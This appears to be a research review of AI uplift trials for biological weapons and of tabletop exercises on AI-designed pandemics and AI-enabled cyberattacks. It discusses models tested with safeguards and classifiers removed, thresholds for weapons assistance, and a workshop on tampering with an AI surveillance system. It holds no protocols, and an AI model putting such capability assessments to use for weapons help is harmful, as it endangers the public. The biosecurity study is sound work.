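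A harmless exercise gave Anthropic more cause for concern. Six biologists, each paired with an LLM expert, designed ways to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a specialist. The pairs did the work in 16 hours, and graders thought it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

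Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, although with only three pairs on each side the evidence is weak. In September 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with five pairs for Claude Mythos 5.1. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart.

Anthropic has become more hesitant in its formal conclusions. A model crosses the lower of its two thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed this threshold, though it says this is hard to establish. A model crosses the higher threshold if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to make new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, but called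 this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It judged with less hesitation that Mythos 5.1 also fell short.

Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Mythos Preview had received the same median. Either there was little progress between the two models, or the scale is too coarse to show the difference.

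### Novices at a computer

Developers once relied on multiple-choice tests to show that their models knew too little biology to be dangerous. That no longer works because models rapidly reached near-perfect scores on most of the public tests, as the research group Epoch AI has shown. But a high score doesn't show what a person can do with the model.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied that question with 57 people who had little or no experience of biological experiments. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered short questions, alternately with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, did longer computing and design tasks either with AI or without it. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, had their usual safeguards.

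Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts using the internet. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them is not entirely fair.

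Novices with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology design problem, for which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants to read the source rather than search for it. If they are right, much of the chatbots' value on the other tasks came from finding the right source. They also report that they left out part of the instructions by mistake, which may have affected the result.

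On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than novices who could choose among models. Of the people with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

### Novices in the laboratory

Three trials have tested people in a laboratory rather than at a computer, and two of these were small pilots. In one, in 2024, Anthropic gave eight people basic laboratory protocols to carry out. It saw no benefit from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without it.

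The other pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory tried a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the chatbot made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. The control group's count after a second attempt is unclear, because the paper reports one additional success, which would make two, but gives a total of three. Experts also helped people who got stuck. While planning the study, the researchers had tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

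*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third trial, which was much larger. The research organisation Active Site brought 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into a laboratory in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A randomly chosen 77 got access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 got the internet with AI tools blocked. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were off. Neither group got a protocol, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who tested their samples did not know who had used AI.

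The trial mainly measured how many people completed three tasks that together resemble producing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and making a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The headline result is therefore weak evidence both for and against AI helping people complete the whole sequence.

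The intermediate results are more useful. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group (p = 0.059), and they finished about six days sooner. The gap was wider and statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, but these are not 21 independent results, because people who are ahead at one step tend to be ahead at the next. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the internet-only group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

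The chat logs partly explain why AI did not help more. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often named the wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

A co-author of the trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), reported that the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions, and that several lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat.

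### Why the results differ

The table leaves out Anthropic's tests that had no internet-only group.

| Trial | Participants | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | GPT-4, without refusals for the biologists | Five written questions | Accuracy up by 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10; not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 people | A version of Claude | Basic laboratory work | No sign of uplift |
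| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | Acquisition plan | Much higher scores with AI |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift*, 2025 | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Three-day laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without, at first attempt |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models, classifiers off | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
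| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Mid-2025 models, usual safeguards | Written and computer tasks | Over 17% accuracy with AI, about 5% without |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 18 biologists | Claude Mythos Preview, safeguards removed | Written laboratory protocol | 4.3 critical errors with AI; significantly better than without |

The kind of task explains most of the pattern. Chatbots are best at supplying information, which is all a written task requires. In the laboratory, a person also has to carry out the instructions, notice when the cells look unhealthy and work out what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a large effect on computer tasks and Hong and colleagues found a doubtful one in the laboratory, although both tested models of about the same age with similarly inexperienced people.

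A task's difficulty also affects whether a trial can detect a benefit from AI. If nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, AI can't raise the success rate much, which was the problem with Anthropic's pilot. If hardly anyone succeeds even with AI, the final scores may not show a real benefit. In the Active Site trial, the clearest gain came in the task that about half the control group could do.

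Refusals explain part of RAND's null result and may explain the students' small gains in OpenAI's trial. They do not explain the laboratory result well, because Active Site's participants did harmless tasks with the classifiers turned off.

Trained biologists may gain more from a chatbot than novices do, because they are better able to ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, although they also need less help to begin with. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. Yet the laboratory trials all used novices or basic tasks. METR argues that trials with expert teams should start now, but concedes that experts are harder to recruit and that success at original research is harder to define.

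Large trials are also slow. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. It cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and METR considers the shortage of people who can run such studies a bigger obstacle than the money. METR proposes a large trial every six months to check whether the quicker tests that developers run before each release are still a good guide. Developers publish their own trials when they release a model, but these are small. For now, the best laboratory evidence concerns models that were more than a year old by late 2026, and newer models could well avoid mistakes like the wrong DNA sequences that held participants back.

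### RAND's reassessment

Brent and McKelvey made their case in 2025, writing for RAND before the Active Site results came out. They argued that people can put much more of the supposedly tacit skill of laboratory work into words than safety assessments had assumed, and that models can now supply those words. They based the first claim on the Norwegian explosives case and supported the second by showing that models released in 2024 could describe the stages of a known virological procedure.

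The Norwegian case is a single success in chemistry, whereas Aum Shinrikyo failed in biology. The second step had no comparison group, and neither did RAND's transcripts of October 2023. A good answer from a model also does not show that a person can follow it.

Judging by the laboratory trials, Brent and McKelvey were probably right that assessors had leaned too heavily on tacit knowledge. The trials so far give little support to the separate claim that the models of 2024 made an attack much more likely. More than half of Active Site's control group learned to grow human cells with no teacher and no chatbot, and Hong and colleagues say that this challenges the belief that such work depends on a mentor. But if people can pick up these skills from YouTube, a chatbot adds less to what they could already do. Evidence that tacit knowledge is a low barrier therefore raises the estimate of the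 overall danger more than the estimate of uplift.

### The 2026 International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from about 100 experts, appeared in February 2026, shortly before the Active Site paper. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia summary, the report concluded that leading models match or exceed experts on tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It gave the example of o3, which outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. It also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

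"Could not rule out" is a reason for precaution, but it is a weaker claim than a finding that novices have gained the ability to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues, citing the same report, say researchers have seldom studied whether high test scores carry over to the laboratory.

The report also raised concerns about biological design tools, which none of the trials above gave to participants. It classed 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

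## Tabletop exercises on a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus

In these pandemic tabletops, someone has already used AI to design a virus, the virus is spreading, and senior people discuss what governments, companies and international bodies should do. The trials of AI help, by contrast, all ended long before anyone could have fallen ill, and none of them gave people a biological design tool. Since the organizers of a tabletop decide in advance that the AI worked, the tabletops are mainly evidence of how people who might help to run a response think about the problem.

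Pandemic tabletop exercises predate the worry about AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security staged Clade X in Washington in 2018. Ten people prominent in national security or epidemic response played US leaders at a series of National Security Council meetings (PreventionWeb, *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed*). The following year, NTI began its own series with the Munich Security Conference. The fourth exercise, in February 2022, brought 19 leaders and experts together online (NTI, 2022). By 2024, organisers at Munich were writing scenarios in which AI played a part in the virus's origin.

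### Munich, February 2024

That February, 24 senior people from security, health and technology took part in a two-move exercise alongside the conference. FP Analytics, the research division of *Foreign Policy* magazine's publisher, ran it with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation working to speed up vaccine development. The fullest account is FP Analytics' *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (2024).

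The organisers put participants in pairs and gave each pair a role whose interests it had to represent. The roles included six governments (Brazil, China, India, Kenya, South Africa and the United States), five international bodies and two invented coalitions, one of health and drug companies and one for the responsible use of AI. This kind of role-play brings out conflicts of interest that experts might otherwise avoid out of politeness. But the China team was imagining China's position, so its statements are poor evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

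The scenario began in December 2025 with news reports of a respiratory illness in Asia that also inflamed the brain. Some scientists thought the virus's mutations looked engineered. Within weeks it reached Europe and Africa, filled hospitals and killed a fifth of the people it infected. Protective equipment and test reagents ran short. A fictional charity, the Global Vaccine Library Consortium, used AI to speed up work on a vaccine, while social media campaigns spread claims that AI was dangerous. The campaigns were especially effective in countries that had poor access to vaccines during COVID-19.

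Most teams focused on the concerns of the country or organization they represented. The World Health Organization (WHO) team and the AI coalition worked together on reliable information about AI-enabled vaccines. The team playing the Africa Centres for Disease Control (Africa CDC) lacked respirators and the India team lacked vaccines, and both sought regional manufacturing and partnerships. The China team complained that unwarranted distrust of China's vaccines during COVID-19 had made it hard to work with other countries. The European Union team wanted enough factories around the world to supply affordable doses to the most vulnerable. The drug companies' coalition replied that global distribution was complicated and that governments would have to work with it early.

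By July 2026, when the second move began, the world had a safe and effective vaccine and the pandemic was slowing. Then an anarchist terror group claimed responsibility. According to intelligence agencies, its members had robbed a high-security laboratory of supplies and equipment, and scientists with grievances had joined them and used AI tools to design and make the virus.

Attention then moved from health to security, and several participants, including the China team, treated the virus as a weapon of mass destruction. The team playing the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs triggered the Secretary-General's Mechanism, the UN's procedure for investigating alleged biological attacks. It warned, however, that it would be hard to establish who was responsible, because the makers had drawn on resources in several countries. The US and EU teams called for tighter laboratory security. Several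 participants complained that obstructive states could easily stall the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons.

The AI coalition had to defend a technology that had helped make both the virus and the vaccine. It argued that the industry had a duty to regulate itself because it best understood the possible misuses, and that punitive rules could stifle life-saving work. The Africa CDC team pointed out that its region had neither produced the virus it was suffering from nor developed the technology used to make it.

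The turn towards security was the most interesting part of the exercise, but the script did much to cause it. Participants learned who had made the virus only after the immediate crisis had eased, so they never had to treat the outbreak as both a disease and a crime scene while people were dying in large numbers. A real government might have to do both at once. For example, vaccine developers would want it to share samples and data as widely as possible, while investigators might want to withhold some of that material.

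### What FP Analytics and CEPI concluded

After the second move, participants dropped their roles and discussed what the exercise implied for the real world. They described screening DNA orders as urgent and essential, because an AI's digital design cannot become a pathogen until someone turns it into physical material. The law did not require screening at the time, and companies had no common standard for it.

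FP Analytics called for more use of AI against disease, better governance of risky technology, coordinated work against disinformation, research-based safety standards for laboratories, fairer access to medical supplies, and steady spending on biodefence. It thought AI design tools were a more serious long-term danger than chatbots, and cited the early RAND and OpenAI studies as evidence that chatbots gave attackers only limited help.

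These conclusions come partly from the participants and partly from FP Analytics' own research, and readers often can't tell which. For example, the passage on tracing an engineered virus to its maker relies on a 2018 study of a neural network trained on 42,364 engineered DNA sequences from 2,230 laboratories. The network identified the right laboratory 48% of the time and included it in its top ten guesses 70% of the time. Those results are impressive, but such a network can only name laboratories in its training data. In the Munich scenario, it might have pointed to the laboratory the terrorists had robbed or to the former workplace of a scientist they had recruited.

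CEPI also had a programme to promote, the 100 Days Mission, which it leads and which aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat appearing. A 100-day timetable came up in the first move of the exercise. In *Bringing the 100 Days Mission to the Munich Security Conference*, written for CEPI, Hebbeler presented the participants' advice as support for the mission. FP Analytics kept control of the research and findings, so there is no reason to suspect CEPI of dictating them. Still, one of the ideas FP Analytics called promising was a shared vaccine library, and the scenario already had a vaccine library consortium at work. The published account doesn't link the vaccine's arrival to any decision by the teams, so the exercise illustrated the idea without testing it.

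### Munich, February 2025

NTI held another exercise in Munich a year later, with a scenario mainly about prevention. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which NTI (2025) had announced for 13 February. Besides the two co-chairs, fourteen people took part. They included two people from the synthetic DNA maker Twist Bioscience, the chair of CEPI, a RAND scientist, the director of the German armed forces' institute of microbiology, and a deputy director from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Nobody listed came from a leading AI developer.

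The virus was an altered relative of one that usually causes mild illness in children. In the scenario, one in ten infections led to paralysis and respiratory failure. The case numbers came from an epidemic model that Deloitte staff had built.

| Move | Fictional date | Cases | Deaths | New information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | Outbreak in 13 countries, with signs of genetic engineering |
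| 2 | 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | Investigators identify the attackers and find that they used biological design tools |
| 3 | 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Distribution of a vaccine begins and an international inquiry opens |

The attackers were KILL-9, an extremist group from the fictional country of Ankovia. Its members wanted an apocalypse and expected to survive it on a well-stocked rural compound. The group had money, and its members included trained microbiologists and virologists. They had posed as a biotechnology startup to buy equipment and synthetic DNA.

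KILL-9 therefore fits the half of Sandbrink's argument in which design tools increase the harm that skilled people can do, whereas most of the uplift trials involve beginners with chatbots.

Participants spent the first move discussing what design tools are, how the group might have used them and why so few safeguards existed. In the second, they discussed how AI changes what states and terrorists can do and might want to do. The scenario then jumped forward a year, during which the death toll rose from under 10,000 to more than 60 million. Participants could not prevent this, because the exercise was not a rehearsal of the response. In the third move, they played members of the inquiry, who had to recommend ways to prevent the next such attack.

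### How participants rated the safeguards

The organisers gave the inquiry six kinds of measure to assess. Participants considered how well each would work, how feasible it was and how much it would hold back useful science, then said whether to adopt it, reject it or explore it further.

| Measure | How participants judged it |
|---|---|
| Managed access: users must show that they are legitimate before they can use a powerful design tool | The most promising option: moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done properly |
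| Incentives, such as grants that depend on following biosecurity rules | Supported, especially at the national level |
| Built-in screening of what a design tool produces | Medium to high potential effectiveness and medium feasibility; current tools immature |
| Codes of conduct and similar norms | Easy to introduce, but doubtful against a determined attacker |
| Punishment, such as sanctions or prosecution | Sharp division; perhaps workable only within a single country |
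| Controls on the data used to train design tools | The least support: disputed effectiveness, low feasibility and possible damage to research |

Severance and colleagues report these judgements in words such as "several" and "most", so the ranking is clear at the top and bottom but unclear in the middle. One participant said that current screening tools "aren't very good", and several warned that codes of conduct could become "security theater".

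The case against data controls was weaker than the participants' verdict suggests. They thought such controls infeasible mainly because huge amounts of biological data are already public. But the proposal covered data that is not yet public or that researchers have not yet generated, and Severance and colleagues acknowledge that there was little discussion of either. Going by the published account, participants mostly rejected a less sensible policy of restricting data that is already public. They may well have been right that the actual proposal is impractical, since somebody would have to decide in advance which future data is dangerous.

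Managed access might not have stopped KILL-9, which employed real scientists and got its materials by posing as a legitimate company. A group that fooled its suppliers might also fool whoever decides who may use a design tool. Under the version that participants considered, the most powerful tools would require extensive checks on a user's institution, scientific credentials and project. A new company with no record might fail these checks, but so might an honest startup or a good researcher at a little-known university. Several participants raised the problem of shutting out legitimate users when they insisted that access must be fair to researchers from all regions. They seem to have said less about the risk of deception, although their own scenario depended on it.

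NTI has since developed the idea further in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which is built around levels of risk, tiers of access and ways to check that users are legitimate.

Several of the six measures together could do more than any one of them, so no single measure has to stop every attacker. Participants discussed intervening at many points between the first idea and the release. They suggested watching for suspicious purchases, payments and communications, and they singled out the moment when a digital design becomes physical material. One compared the task to regulating cryptocurrency, where authorities have learned to trace digital assets. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND similarly called for layers of safeguards that reinforce one another. Guerra also thought AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous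 thresholds in biology.

### Disagreement about the remaining barriers

Participants agreed that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop, and none wanted to wait before acting. They also broadly agreed that, so far, only technically sophisticated groups could use design tools to help make something like the fictional virus.

They disagreed about how long that would last. Some expected the technologies to merge, so that a user could describe a goal to an LLM and it would direct design tools and robotic laboratories to do the work with hardly any human involvement. Others argued that several obstacles would remain whatever AI could do, because an attacker would still need reagents, equipment, suitable facilities and the skill to use them, which a model doesn't supply by explaining a protocol.

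The Active Site trial, which began four months after the exercise, gave the sceptics some support, because no more novices finished the laboratory work with chatbots than without them. But the trial provides little evidence about KILL-9, whose virologists already had laboratory skills. None of the trials has measured whether a design tool lets experts make something more dangerous than they could have made without it, which is what matters for such a group.

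The stronger reply to the sceptics is that a robotic laboratory could replace some of the manual skill for people who can get access to one. They would still need materials, and the laboratory's operator would be another company that might notice something odd about them. Both sides therefore have reason to want better checks on suppliers and laboratories, even if they never agree on how much a chatbot helps.

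One participant argued that governments usually have the expertise to make biological weapons and so have less need of AI. Another thought that AI would mostly help terrorists to attack and states to defend themselves, through better outbreak detection and faster vaccines. Those defences would help rich countries with strong health services more than most of the world, and in the scenario 60 million people died despite AI-assisted vaccine development.

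The participants' verdict that the scenario was plausible was the first of the report's six findings.

### Recommendations from the authors

The findings describe the participants' discussion. The four recommendations come from Severance and colleagues, who note that participants do not necessarily share them.

They want governments, industry and philanthropists to fund research on safeguards for biological AI. They also want governments to set up AI safety and security institutes that cover biosecurity. They call for a global platform to spread good practice, and for health and security agencies to use AI to detect outbreaks, develop vaccines and look for signs of weapons programmes.

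Most of these proposals follow fairly naturally from the discussion. The one for national institutes seems to come more from Severance and colleagues, since their account of what participants said hardly mentions such institutes. The proposal for a global platform does draw on the discussion. Participants thought that the Biological Weapons Convention and the WHO lacked the technical expertise and speed to deal with AI, but they had little appetite for new treaties or formal regimes. They preferred an official forum where countries could compare risks and discuss red lines. Severance and colleagues offer the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI itself had set up, as an example to build on.

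Severance and colleagues do not report that participants endorsed this forum. Participants had asked for something official, and the forum is unofficial because a non-profit organisation runs it. The organisation may still reasonably recommend its own work if the work is good.

### RAND's Viral Uplift exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND exercise in which someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a pandemic. Several states and non-state groups then race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the exercise ten times with a total of 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject experts, or about 12 per session.

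Viral Uplift belongs to a series called Day After AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In its account of another scenario from the series, RAND says participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads the meeting, staff present possible courses of action, and the committee recommends one to the president. These sessions are tabletop exercises because nobody plays an opponent who can react, though RAND sometimes calls them games.

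Deterrence cannot prevent an accident, and officials may have no culprit to pursue while the virus spreads. In the arms race that follows, they do have to deter deliberate use, because governments and armed groups have just seen what such a virus can do. Officials must handle the health emergency and the arms race together, whereas the 2024 exercise kept them separate.

Shenk and colleagues found that participants' views of the threat, and the policies they recommended, consistently depended on a few underlying judgements:

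- whether AI is a force multiplier for biological threats or a game changer
- whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on particular threat actors
- where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lie
- how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress

This is more useful than a list of preferred policies because it helps explain why sensible people want different things. An official who thinks AI only amplifies a familiar danger will probably ask for more of the existing biodefence, while a colleague who thinks AI has changed the danger fundamentally may want new institutions or emergency powers. They can argue about those powers for a long time without noticing that they disagree about what AI has changed.

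Whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer is largely a factual question, which uplift trials can help answer. So far, they suggest that AI is a force multiplier, with a strong effect on written work and a doubtful one in the laboratory, at least with older models. The choice between restricting models and pursuing attackers also depends partly on facts, such as how many capable models anyone can already download and how often intelligence agencies detect a group like KILL-9 in time.

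The other two judgements are more political. Experiments can't determine how much medical research a president should give up for a given reduction in risk, or at what point a rival's weapons programme justifies a forceful response, especially if the rival says it is working only on vaccines.

### Why participants put surveillance first

Participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability for the US government to build. Shenk and colleagues also list monitoring the spread of AI-enabled weapons and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence. They propose playbooks showing how officials might use these capabilities.

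Surveillance probably came first because people who disagree about the threat can still support it. It is useful whether AI is a multiplier or a game changer, and whether the outbreak began with an accident, an attack or an infected animal. It also requires no agreement on how to regulate AI companies.

Surveillance detects a virus only once it is circulating, so it can't prevent the release, though it can shorten the disaster that follows. Participants are also bound to notice the lack of early warning in a scenario that opens with a pandemic.

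An AI-based biological surveillance system may also become a target. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop in which groups of experts examined such a system from an attacker's point of view. They concluded that it would not be much use for designing a harmful agent, and that including it in such a plan made the work slower and more complicated than simpler methods did. They worried more that someone could interfere with the system to make it raise false alarms, which could distract from a real attack or destroy confidence in its warnings.

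The workshop dealt with a single defined technology, so its result does not apply to the tools in the NTI scenario. It does show what participants can discover when the organisers leave open whether AI helps the attacker. The groups rejected the most discussed danger and found another. Participants at Munich could not have reached a similar conclusion, because their scripts included the premise that the AI worked.

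### What ten runs add to one

A single session can't show whether its outcome depended on the scenario or on who took part. If one forceful participant persuades everyone else to support managed access, the after-action report will record a consensus, but nobody can know whether a different 14 people would have reached it. Repeating the scenario with new participants starts to separate the two effects.

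A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose that some judgement, such as the one about force multipliers, turns out to be decisive in every one of n sessions. Let p be the share of all similar groups for which it would be decisive. The lowest value of p that still fits the results reasonably well, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

pⁿ = 0.05

For one session, p is 0.05, so the result is compatible with the judgement mattering to as few as 5% of groups. For ten sessions, p is about 0.74, so an organiser who sees the same thing in all ten can be fairly confident that it would happen in at least about 74% of similar groups. Shenk and colleagues write "consistently" but do not claim ten out of ten for each judgement, so 74% is an upper limit on what their exercise could establish.

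The calculation also assumes that the groups are independent and come from the same population as the people who would manage a real crisis. RAND can partly meet this condition by recruiting actual officials. But repeating the exercise doesn't correct errors that all the runs share. If the scenario is misleading, it will mislead all ten groups in much the same way, and ten groups of people who work on American national security will repeat the habits of that profession. Participants in the 2024 exercise played the roles of China, Kenya and the drug companies, whereas all participants in RAND's format advise the US president.

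Girven, who co-wrote the Viral Uplift report, sees each run as additional data on how people reason, hesitate and decide under deep uncertainty, and describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's AGI centre has run hundreds of simulations, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*. The exercise would be more informative if it were run more like an experiment, varying one feature at a time. For example, RAND could tell half the groups that the release was accidental and the other half that it was deliberate, then compare what they recommend.

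### Where the exercises agree

Participants in all three exercises treated AI as part of both the threat and the defence. In the 2024 and 2025 Munich exercises, AI helped produce the vaccine, and participants worried that clumsy regulation would hold back medicine. RAND's groups also had to weigh security against progress. The EU and China teams called for better outbreak detection in 2024, Severance and colleagues recommend it, and RAND's participants ranked it first. The two Munich groups also agreed that the step from digital design to physical material is a good place to stop an attacker, and that the Biological Weapons Convention is too weak.

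This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers. The field is small, and the same people and organisations are involved in several of the exercises, so they may agree because they have been talking to one another for years rather than because they are right. Jane Halton, who chairs CEPI's board, attended the 2024 Munich conference at which CEPI co-hosted its exercise. She also took part in NTI's exercise in 2025, as did Gerald Epstein of RAND.

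The exercises differ most in what participants wanted first. The 2024 teams spent half their time in a simulated health emergency and asked for vaccines, supplies and public trust. NTI's participants favoured managed access, and RAND's favoured surveillance. These were reasonable answers to different questions, so they don't show that the groups disagreed about which measure is best. NTI's inquiry was limited to six ways to prevent the misuse of design tools, and outbreak surveillance was not one of them. RAND's groups were advising a government on what it should be able to do.

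### Exercises in 2026

NTI does not appear to have staged a successor at Munich in 2026. NTI (2026) lists no tabletop exercise there, but it does list a roundtable on modernising the Biological Weapons Convention, where participants discussed using AI to check whether states comply. According to Table.Media's *Between deterrence and civil protection* (2026), people at the conference did examine scenarios involving chemical, biological and radiological risks.

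The larger health exercises of the year did not give AI a role in the virus's origin. In June, CEPI, RAND and Brown University's Pandemic Center ran one in Malaysia for senior defence and health leaders from four continents. *New models of health-defence collaboration* (Hebbeler, Cameron and Zakaria, 2026) describes the scenario, in which a new pathogen of unknown origin appeared on a docked naval vessel and at a music festival in the same port city. Participants from both sectors gave top priority to joint, sustained investment in vaccines and other medical countermeasures. They also wanted secure laboratories with early warning systems, military and civilian logistics that work together, fair access for poorer countries, and action against disinformation before a crisis starts.

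In September, more than 120 experts joined an exercise in Jakarta that CEPI ran with Indonesia's health ministry. CEPI's *Indonesia steps up Southeast Asia’s outbreak preparedness with pandemic simulation exercise* (2026) describes the threat only as a new "Disease X", the usual name for a disease nobody has identified yet. The health minister, Budi Gunadi Sadikin, said the country was using the event to stress-test its rapid diagnostics and genome sequencing network.

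The Malaysian exercise is roughly comparable to the first move at Munich in 2024, when no one yet knew who had made the virus. CEPI helped to organise both exercises, and both featured its 100-day target, so some similarity was inevitable. But the participants in Malaysia heard nothing about AI and still asked for much the same things as the Munich teams: faster vaccines, fair distribution, cooperation between sectors and public trust. Hebbeler and colleagues argue that outbreaks strain the same systems and need similar responses whatever their cause. If so, an AI-designed virus changes the work of hospitals and vaccine makers mainly by being worse than a natural one, and the case for including AI in the scenario depends on questions of prevention, blame and deterrence that do not arise in a natural outbreak.

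## Exercises on AI-enabled cyberattacks

In the 2024 Munich exercise, participants learned who had made the virus only once the pandemic was slowing. Officials in cyber exercises rarely get that much time. They are told that water, power or transport has failed and that people have died, and they have to choose a response while still arguing over whether the culprit is a state, a criminal gang or an AI agent that nobody controls. Most of these exercises are scripted tabletops, but in July 2026 one think tank had an AI agent play the attacker.

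### How a cyberattack could cause mass deaths

A cyberattack can kill people by making a system dangerous, such as a dam, a water-treatment plant or a driverless car. It can also kill by cutting off something people need to survive, such as heating in winter or power to an intensive care ward.

In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri (2025) describe three exercises that cover both routes. They ran the exercises at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where senior people from government, industry and universities played the US cabinet. The scenarios were about deadly attacks by Russia, China and Iran rather than about AI, but they show the scale of disaster organisers have in mind. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, AI agents are the attackers.

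| Exercise | What the attack hits | Deaths in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems | 26 in Los Angeles |
| CSIS, Russia | The US electricity grid, in midwinter | A few, indirectly |
| CSIS, China | A water plant in Chicago | Some of the thousands poisoned |
| CSIS, Iran | The Hoover Dam | Thousands |

Even the Hoover Dam scenario has a far lower death toll than the fictional pandemic in NTI's 2025 exercise, which killed more than 60 million people. A virus keeps spreading from its victims to new ones, whereas one dam's failure doesn't cause others to fail.

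The loss of one service can disrupt others, though, because infrastructure systems depend on one another. RAND considers it probable that damage to one system will harm another. The Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* describes a similar pattern in a 2017 game. Attacks on sectors with strong links to the rest of the economy caused further failures, many of them life-threatening, while the effects of deadly attacks on other sectors stayed largely contained. The college advised the government to focus on energy, transport, communications, water and nuclear power.

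Many of these failures would cause deaths in hospitals. In April 2026, Joshua Corman, a former strategist at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), ran a game for about 30 insurance executives in which hackers disrupted 5,000 water utilities. A day later in the scenario, 2,000 hospitals had no water, some were evacuating patients in the July heat, and insulin was running short. Hackers can also attack a hospital's suppliers. A London hospital trust concluded in 2025 that a 2024 ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death.

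When people die because a service is missing, the toll depends heavily on how long the service stays down. Roughly:

deaths ≈ people affected × extra risk of death per day × days

Suppose, as an invented example, that a million people lose a service for ten days and that each day without it adds a one-in-a-million risk of death. About ten people would die. To cause a thousand deaths, the attackers would have to increase the product of these three numbers a hundredfold by reaching more people, prolonging the outage or choosing a service whose loss is more dangerous. The daily risk also rises as generators run out of fuel and pharmacies run out of stock, so one long outage is worse than several short ones. Physical damage matters so much because it can prolong an outage. Staff can often restore a computer from a backup within days, but a city can't repair its water mains that quickly.

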